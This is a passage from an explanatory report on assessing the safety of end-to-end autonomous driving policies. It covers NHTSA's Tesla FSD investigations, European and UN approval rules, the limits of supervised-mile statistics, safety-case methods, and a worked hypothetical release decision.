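Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is closer to an end-to-end learned policy. It steers, brakes and accelerates using only cameras, while a driver supervises.

NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in reduced visibility in October 2024. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that glare or airborne dust had impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's data included further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

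Those findings concern individual crashes, and whether they amount to a safety defect is unsettled. NHTSA still referred to an "alleged defect" in a July 2026 letter to Tesla. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes NHTSA's review of six more incidents. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

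Tesla had developed an update to the part of FSD that detects impaired cameras. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In the July letter, NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes don't affect the driving policy, but they may make the driver slower to take over.

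The agency was also still asking which software version each car had been running. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla has changed the system substantially since then. Without the version numbers, the nine crashes can't be counted as failures of Tesla's current end-to-end policy.

A second investigation, which NHTSA (2025) opened as a preliminary evaluation in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million vehicles. It followed reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven against traffic. Carrier Management (2025) put the number of reports at 58, including 14 crashes. By December, according to All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge*, there were at least 80: 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media.

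When NHTSA opened the case, it said that FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". In its December letter, it referred more cautiously to manoeuvres that "may constitute traffic safety violations". Tesla then obtained an extension to 23 February 2026 for part of its answer because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA's record of the request. None of these documents is a finding of a defect. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 80 reports, because they depend on who chose to complain.

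### What crash reports leave out

A report that FSD was on during a crash doesn't show that FSD caused it. The driver may have pressed the accelerator, or another car may have left no time to stop. FSD's role can also be missed if the driver takes over one second before impact and so appears to have been in control. NHTSA therefore counts a crash if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact.

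It can be difficult to establish even whether a driving system was active during a crash. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data show driver assistance was on in a fatal New Jersey crash. That doesn't explain whether the system missed the stop sign, detected it but didn't respond, or planned to stop too late.

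The public often can't see the part of a report that would explain the cause. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more US deaths in crashes where Tesla had reported one of the two systems as active, and they question how much anyone can learn from the redacted records. (Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler system.)

Some crashes can be missing from the data. Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash may destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company's statistics may undercount the worst cases. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. A separate NHTSA audit, opened in August 2025, concerns late and possibly incomplete reports. Companies must report certain crashes within one or five days, but Neowin's *NHTSA opens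 fresh investigation into Tesla* explains that Tesla had submitted some reports several months or more after the crashes happened.

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, should eventually provide more direct evidence because it carries passengers with no driver. NHTSA records that its commercial service began in Austin on 3 September 2026, and the agency is auditing how Tesla certified the car. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports eight crashes in NHTSA's November data. Four involved driverless cars moving at less than 5 miles per hour, with no injuries. The other four involved supervised test cars, one travelling at 53 miles per hour, and Tesla redacted the descriptions of all four. Without the number of miles driven in each mode, we can't tell whether eight crashes is a good record. NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed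 in school zones, but the evidence so far is a complaint and social media videos.

An assessor with access to the developer's data can learn much more from a crash than a reader of public reports can. With the sensor recording and planned path, the assessor can replay the scene, restore the visibility or remove the obstacle, and check whether the plan changes. NHTSA asked Tesla for video and drawings of the planned path in every reduced-visibility crash. Even a complete explanation of nine crashes wouldn't show how often the same failure occurs without causing harm.

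### Approval in Europe

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of tests. According to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*, RDW concluded that "proper use" of the system contributes to road safety. This conclusion applies to the car and an attentive driver together. CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands* quotes RDW saying that a car with FSD "is not self-driving" and that the driver must always maintain control.

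The conditions have since changed. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to restrict how far the system can exceed the speed limit. In a 50 km/h zone, the maximum would fall from 75 to 55 km/h, which would shorten the braking distance from 43 to 23 m at a deceleration of 5 m/s².

EU-wide approval requires a vote by member states. On 1 December, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, said in its *Q&A* (2026) that the vote might take place on 15 December and that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed, so outsiders can't easily judge the evidence behind the Dutch decision.

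### Supervised rides in London

Uber and Wayve launched their London service on 3 September 2026 with a trained driver in every car. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial. Removing the driver needs separate approval, and Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver* says it isn't clear how long that will take.

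Wayve (2026) announced the service as the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. News reports of the launch give the fleet size and fares, but no mileage, crash count or takeover rate. They describe two takeovers. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* mentions a brief one at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration. Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* describes the other, in which the car braked sharply and the driver took control after the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. Wayve later said it was confident the system would have coped.

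Nobody can tell from the ride whether Wayve was right, because the takeover prevented the outcome that would have shown it. The trial is also small. If all 15 cars drove 100 miles every day for a year, they would cover about 550,000 miles. Even if nobody were injured in that year, the true injury rate could still be about seven times the US average in the RAND report. London's rate would be a fairer comparison.

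### Why supervised miles don't measure driverless safety

Let $q$ be the share of would-be crashes that the driver prevents. Leaving aside crashes that the driver causes, the two rates are related by

$$r_{\text{supervised}}=(1-q)\,r_{\text{driverless}}$$

Suppose a supervised fleet has one crash per million miles. If its drivers prevent 90% of crashes, the same cars without drivers would crash every 100,000 miles. If its drivers prevent 99%, the cars would crash every 10,000 miles without them. The supervised record alone can't show which is true.

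*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) shows how far the rates can differ. Supervised test cars from several companies in San Francisco had 15.7 crashes per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, but driverless cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, had 58.6 under a pilot permit and 63.9 under a deployment permit. Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles, but that is enough to show its rate was well above the supervised average. Because the supervised figure isn't for Cruise alone, the comparison doesn't show how many crashes Cruise's own safety drivers had been preventing.

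Takeovers provide more information than crashes if the developer investigates each one. A simulation can continue the drive from the moment of takeover as if the human had not intervened, and Waymo's 2020 data include collisions simulated this way. For the van, the outcome would depend on how far the doors opened and whether anyone stepped out. The developer should therefore run several plausible continuations and report how many end in a crash.

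Supervised miles measure supervised safety, but only for drivers similar to those who supervised them. A trained operator who is paid to watch the road may have a much higher $q$ than a car owner. Popa reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after somebody filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep. People may also pay less attention as the system improves. If a new version makes half as many dangerous mistakes but its drivers catch 80% of them instead of 95%, the number of crashes doubles.

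### When old miles count for new software

Tesla can collect miles faster than any robotaxi company. Tesla said in a public statement, listed in NHTSA's July letter, that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, the fleet would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about 32 hours. But the figure apparently includes miles that people drove themselves, and its FSD miles are supervised and come from different software versions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

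Retraining can change the whole policy, so a good record for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. Any crash that the new version has is either one that the old version would have had too, or a regression, meaning a new failure in a situation the old version handled. That gives an upper limit:

$$r_{\text{new}}\le r_{\text{old}}+r_{\text{regression}}$$

Miles driven with the old version put an upper bound on its injury and death rates. To bound what regressions add to those rates in the new version, the developer has to run both versions through the same situations and count those that only the new one fails. If regressions may add no more than a tenth of the average US injury rate, then by the rule of three the developer needs about 39 million miles' worth of representative situations without a regression that causes an injury. The same standard for deaths requires about 2.75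 billion miles' worth. Miles from the old version can therefore support a claim about injuries in the new version much more easily than one about deaths.

To compare the two versions, the developer can run the new one on recorded drives and simulate only the stretches where its plans differ from the old one's. Small differences still matter if they can build up, so the new version needs its own stability tests. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for similar evidence, including how the company defines a "regression" and the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update.

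How much of the old record survives depends on what changed:

| Change | What old miles can still support | What the developer should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Display or booking software only | Nearly everything, if driver alerts are the same | A check that the driving outputs are identical |
| Runtime guard only | How often the policy makes unsafe proposals | Guard tests, including needless braking |
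| Retrained policy, same car and roads | Rates of frequent events, after a comparison of both versions | Stability, causality and robustness tests, then new road miles |
| New sensors, vehicle or country | Mainly a collection of difficult situations to test | The whole assessment |

The last row applies to Tesla's American miles. RDW said the US and EU versions of FSD are "NOT comparable", so those miles can't count towards a European claim unless Tesla shows which differences matter and how they affect the driving.

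## Combining the evidence into a release decision

For one policy, an assessor may have a benchmark score, several sets of test results, measurements of a guard and a few million road miles. These results have no common unit, so the assessor cannot add them up. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that collecting such evidence is no longer enough to release an automated vehicle, and that the developer also needs a safety case with a coherent argument for why the remaining risk is reasonable.

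### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed processor or a software error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation occurs and how easily the driver could avoid harm. Together, the three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are.

A system can also be dangerous without a fault. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-off driving feature that misjudges the road and switches on where the driver still needs to steer. Because the driver remained responsible for the car, the fault analysis put this hazard in the lowest class, which requires only ordinary quality management. But the injuries could be severe, so ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, still required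 an assessment of the remaining risk.

Most failures of end-to-end policies belong under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a policy not yielding to a pedestrian because of how it was trained. The developer has to choose a principle for acceptable risk, for example that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and turn it into a measurable target for each class of scenario.

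ISO 26262 is also a problem for driverless cars because it defines controllability by the driver's reactions. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points this out and proposes instead rating how reliably the car's own fallback reaches a safe stop in time. The rating has to state the conditions it applies to, because a car that can normally pull over may be unable to if the hard shoulder is blocked.

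| Document | What it covers | What the developer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | How to rate controllability without a driver |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, including foreseeable misuse | The acceptable risk in each class of scenario |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring in use | How to generate artificial edge cases |
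| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems that don't need constant supervision, including after release | How much validation is enough when one network does nearly all the driving |
| UL 4600 | Criteria for judging a safety case | How to build the argument |

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that it is difficult to justify the safety of end-to-end systems by standards alone because validated standards for them are lacking.

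### Approval rules in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving themselves. They include Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which doesn't automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory, including the United States, then decides through its own process whether to adopt it. Canada will probably update its own vehicle standards in the coming years, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

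The other text is a UN Regulation with the draft number 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) formally notified its members of the draft on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was still pending at the start of December.

Japan's representative said that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. NHTSA's summary of the draft also lists requirements for driving, interaction with users and the manufacturer's test environment.

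Neither NHTSA's summary nor the one in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mentions stability or causal evidence by name. This is unsurprising, since *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the approach as technology-neutral, and a test for causal confusion is mainly relevant to learned systems. A developer would therefore probably have to include such tests in the safety case. An assessor should check the final regulation and its guidance for specific requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group has listed generating evidence for safety cases among the items that need more work.

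The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but a developer still has to work out which tests would show that a learned policy reaches that level of safety.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from an older method based on claims, arguments and evidence. It adds defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and side claims, which justify a step in the argument. It also limits arguments to five kinds of step. Here is how a developer might use them to support the claim that a policy is stable:

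- Concretion makes the claim specific. After a sideways push of up to half a metre, the car stays in its lane and returns to within 0.2 m of its path in three seconds.
- Decomposition divides the claim into smaller ones for straight roads, bends and junctions.
- Substitution replaces recovery on the road with recovery in a simulator. This needs a side claim that the simulator is accurate enough.
- Calculation turns 300 recoveries in 300 independent scenes into a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence.
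- Evidence incorporation connects the calculation to the test records for a particular software version.

One defeater might be that the simulator blurs the road edge once the car leaves the recorded path. This would undermine the side claim even if the calculation were correct. The developer then has to refute the defeater, perhaps with runs on a closed track, or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

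The aim is a judgement that no credible new information would change. That is a very high standard for a car on public roads, because nobody can list every obstacle it might meet. An assessor can at least ask who looked for defeaters (reasons the judgement might be wrong), how long they spent and whether they were independent of the team that wanted the release.

### The Warwick–Wayve case study

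Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end driving system. Six of the seven researchers are at the University of Warwick and one is at Wayve. They are a different group from the one that wrote the 2023 survey of end-to-end driving.

The safety argument starts with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and replaces it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. This step relies on a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct, which is probably the hardest part to defend for an end-to-end policy. If nobody wrote a requirement about pedestrians in unusual clothing, the vehicle could meet every requirement and still hit such a pedestrian.

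The argument then follows the product's life. It has five steps for setting requirements, six for testing and four for the period after release. At each of these 15 steps, the developer has to show that five factors are adequate:

- people
- tools, which the original manufacturing model calls machines
- methods
- materials, such as datasets and test results
- the organisational environment

The sixth factor, measurement, checks the evidence for each of the other five, so each step has ten subcases. There are at least 150 subcases in total, not counting defeaters. Chen and colleagues manage the subcases in spreadsheets and plan to generate the diagrams automatically.

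The published case study covers the materials used to set requirements, the people who do the testing and the methods used after release. The part on requirements includes a scored assessment of the training and test data. The evidence on testing consists of the CVs of test managers, developers and others, with reports that check their qualifications. The evidence on the methods used after release consists of documented procedures and audit reports.

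This evidence has some value, because an unqualified team could easily run a bad recovery test. But it supports what Loba and colleagues call a process argument, about how people developed and assessed the vehicle. A product argument, about the vehicle itself, would also need driving results. A team could satisfy all 150 subcases with a car that doesn't yield to pedestrians, if the test materials never covered that behaviour. The categories in Chen and colleagues' breakdown come from stages of development rather than the ways a car can crash, so their claim that it ensures exhaustive coverage is too strong.

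Their present measures use qualitative criteria, which they acknowledge are "insufficient to support the argument of complex evidence". They plan to look for more quantitative ways to express confidence in evidence. Failure rates from stability, causality and robustness tests could partly meet this need as materials in the testing phase.

### Finding where the remaining risk lies

Every safety case leaves some risk, and a causal model can help the developer find the sources of that risk. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposes basing safety cases on such a model and defines four categories of evidence. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, in a form that a computer can check. The model combines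 fixed rules, probabilities and causal links, and the paper illustrates it with examples of analysing driving hazards and deriving safety requirements.

These models show how a hazard leads to harm, whereas the earlier causal graph showed what might influence a policy's plan. Suppose the hazard is a stopped vehicle in dense fog, the policy may react too late, and the guard may then fail to brake. The probability of a crash on any trip is

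$$P(\text{crash})=P(\text{hazard})\times P(\text{late}\mid\text{hazard})\times P(\text{guard fails}\mid\text{hazard, late})$$

Suppose the hazard occurs on 0.1% of trips. Sixty fog tests without a late reaction put the probability of one at no more than about 5%, and 29 consecutive catches by the guard put its probability of failure at no more than about 10%. Multiplying the three gives at most one crash in 200,000 trips. The two test bounds each have 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90% confidence.

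But the last probability applies only in fog, after the policy has reacted late. If the 29 catches came from tests in clear weather, they can't be used to estimate it. A guard that shares the policy's cameras might miss half of these vehicles, which would raise the crash rate to one in 40,000 trips. The developer should therefore test the guard in fog next. However, the model can't be used to find a hazard that nobody has included in it, such as a wall with a road painted on it.

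### Setting pass marks before testing

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) warns that a team that gathers evidence before framing its safety argument tends to build the argument around that evidence. The paper says this bias has led to severe incidents, for example in aviation. It recommends developing the argument along with the vehicle from the earliest stages.

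Setting a pass mark after seeing the results allows the same bias. Suppose a policy collides in 11 of 300 foggy scenes. A developer who hasn't yet set a pass mark could decide that avoiding a collision in 95% of scenes is enough, and the policy would pass with 96%.

Repeated attempts are harder to notice. If a policy fails one recovery in 100, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 scenes without a failure. If the developer can try up to ten times, with new scenes each time, the chance of at least one clean result rises to about 40%. The test plan should therefore fix the software version, how scenes are selected, the number of attempts, the consequences of failure and the pass mark. If the pass mark turns out to be badly chosen, the developer can change it, but should record why and test on fresh scenes.

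The pass mark also has to reflect how often the tested situation occurs. If a car is pushed off its path once every 1,000 km and fails to recover from 1% of those pushes, it leaves its lane once every 100,000 km. If it is pushed every 10 km, the same failure rate means a lane departure every 1,000 km, which is far too often.

### A hypothetical release decision

The following hypothetical case uses invented results. A company wants to run driverless taxis in one American city, on streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h and in visibility of 50 m or more. The company and an outside assessor agreed on the pass marks before testing.

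| Evidence | Claim | Pass mark | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | The policy handles ordinary routes well enough to justify further testing | At least 950 of 1,000 new simulated routes finished without a violation, and no collisions | 972 finished; the other 28 were long waits |
| Recovery tests | The car recovers from each listed disturbance without leaving its lane | 300 of 300 scenes for each type of disturbance | 300 of 300 for each |
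| Scene edits | The car yields to pedestrians because they are there | In closed loop, it yields in 300 of 300 scenes and drives on in at least 285 when the pedestrian is removed | 300 and 296 |
| Severity steps | The car drives safely in visibility of 50 m or more | No collisions in 300 scenes at each of 200, 100, 75 and 50 m | 0, 0, 2 and 11 collisions |
| Safeguard misses | The guard catches at least 99% of inserted unsafe plans and 90% of the policy's own | 299 of 299 inserted plans and 29 of 29 recorded failures | All caught |
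| Road miles | The injury rate is no higher than the US average | 3.9 million supervised miles without an injury, including in simulated continuations of every takeover | 4 million miles without an injury |

The assessor then looked for the strongest defeater of each claim. The original claim about the severity steps had already failed, so the defeater there concerns the passes at 100 and 200 m.

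| Evidence | Strongest defeater | Developer's response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | The developer tuned the policy to similar routes | An outside body wrote the routes after the developer froze the software | Pass, for screening only |
| Recovery tests | The simulator's images are wrong away from the recorded path | Thirty repeat runs on a track gave similar deviations | Pass |
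| Scene edits | Simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones | Track runs with dummies, by day and night, gave the same responses | Pass |
| Severity steps | Real fog affects the cameras more than simulated fog does | The policy planned similarly on recordings from measured fog | Fail at 75 and 50 m; provisional pass from 100 m |
| Safeguard misses | The guard and the policy miss the same hazard | Separate radar reduces the risk; the developer records the rest as remaining risk | Pass, with that risk stated |
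| Road miles | Safety drivers prevented the injuries | No simulated continuation of a takeover led to an injury | Pass for injuries; no conclusion about deaths |

The company can't have the release it asked for. When a fallback claim goes slightly beyond its evidence, Shinde and colleagues say the developer can qualify the claim, do more testing or restrict the operational design domain. If the gap is large, they treat the claim as invalid unless the design or the domain changes. The same options apply here, so the assessor could approve a service limited to visibility of 100 m or more.

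Because the developer chose the narrower limit of 100 m after seeing the results, it should run another 300 fresh scenes at that visibility. The car also has to recognise when fog is thickening and stop somewhere safe. If its estimate of visibility can be 30% too high, it might estimate 100 m when the true visibility is 77 m, and keep driving. It would have to start leaving the road when its estimate falls to 130 m, or earlier if finding a safe place takes time.

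The lack of evidence about deaths is a reason to start with a small fleet. Four million miles without an injury put an upper bound of 0.75 per million miles on the injury rate. In the worst case, with injuries at that rate and all of them fatal, twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cause about 0.55 deaths a year, and a thousand cars would cause about 27. The true figures should be much lower, but the road miles alone can't show that.

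A different failure could block the release altogether. Suppose the car had yielded to pedestrians in only 270 of the 300 scenes. Almost every city street has pedestrians, so no reasonable limit on weather or hours would keep the car away from them. The company would have to repair the policy and test it again. Putting safety drivers back wouldn't solve the problem without evidence that they can catch this failure in time.

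An unanswered defeater can also block release. If nobody had tested the car with dummies on a track, the assessor wouldn't know whether the simulated result applied to real pedestrians. The claim would remain unproven, so the driverless service couldn't start until someone ran the test.

### Why one good result can't make up for a bad one

A total across all four levels of visibility would hide the fog failures, because 98.9% of the runs had no collision. An average driving score would hide them too, as would averaging scores across the criteria.

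The criteria cover different ways a car can crash. Recovering perfectly from a gust of wind doesn't make a car less likely to hit a pedestrian it ignores, so the release rule should require a pass on every criterion within the approved domain.

There is a reasonable argument for allowing some trade-offs. Abbaspour and colleagues list a positive risk balance among the principles under ISO 21448, meaning that the overall safety benefit outweighs any new risks. If a car prevents 100 injuries at intersections and causes five in fog, fewer people are hurt. But this comparison requires injury rates for both situations, which test scores don't provide. Even with those rates, somebody would have to decide whether it is fair, for example, to move risk from passengers to pedestrians.

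A guard can compensate for a weakness in the policy, because both affect whether a given crash happens. The safety claim then has to cover the policy and guard together, and the tests have to include the situations where the policy is weak. The guard's 299 catches of inserted plans wouldn't be enough to show that it compensates for the policy's 30 failures to yield, since the guard might have missed those pedestrians too.

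### What to repeat after an update

Suppose the company retrains the policy on foggy scenes so that it can return to the 50 m limit. This could also change how the car responds to pedestrians in clear weather, so repeating only the fog tests wouldn't be enough. Among the steps that Chen and colleagues list for managing a change are assessing its impact, repeating verification and validation, and updating the safety case. For this policy, with the same car and an unchanged guard, the developer could divide the evidence as follows:

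| Existing evidence | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Stability proof for the controller that follows the planned path | Keep it if the new plans stay within the speeds and curves it covers |
| Checks that edited images are free of leftover traces | Keep them if the images are the same |
| Comparison of simulator and track results | Repeat a sample, because the new network may react to different flaws in the images |
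| Average score, recovery tests, scene edits and severity steps | Repeat them all, using fresh scenes as well as the old ones |
| Guard's catches of inserted plans | Keep them only if the guard uses none of the policy's outputs |
| Guard's catches of the policy's own failures | Repeat with failures of the new version |
| Road miles | Keep the old record only with a limit on regressions, and collect new miles |

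The old scenes show whether the new version has lost an ability the previous one had, but estimating its failure rate requires the fresh scenes.

A sensible order is to run the quick simulations first and return to the road with safety drivers only after the new version has passed every closed-loop test. The cars in service can continue with the old version and the 100 m limit. Each piece of evidence in the safety case should be labelled with the software version it came from, so nobody accidentally uses a result from the old policy to approve the new one.

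### The case for judging by outcomes alone

One could object that all these criteria are proxies for what matters, which is whether people get hurt, and that a car with an excellent injury record is safe even if it fails a test with edited images. The pass marks also involve judgement, and there is little published evidence that policies which meet them have fewer crashes on the road. High scores on open-loop benchmarks have already proved a poor guide to closed-loop driving. A developer could spend months working to pass a test that does nothing for safety, while human drivers continue to cause injuries that its cars might have prevented.

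This is a good reason to check the proxies against outcomes wherever possible. If a car passes every scene-edit test but has repeated near misses with real pedestrians, the test or its pass mark is wrong. A long, safe driverless record with the same software in the same conditions should count for more than a failed simulator test, provided that somebody can explain the failure. The monitoring in the UN rules could supply both kinds of evidence.

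But outcome data comes too late to justify the first release. The company needed 3.9 million miles to support its claim about injuries, and a similar claim about deaths would need far more. It can't collect those miles without putting cars on public roads, so the decision to release has to rest on other evidence.

A good record in ordinary conditions is also weak evidence of safety in unusual ones. If 1% of the company's four million miles were driven in visibility below 100 m, that is only 40,000 miles. Driving them without an injury would put an upper limit of 75 per million miles on the injury rate, almost 100 times the US average. The severity test found the danger after 600 simulated runs at 75 and 50 m visibility, without exposing anyone to injury.
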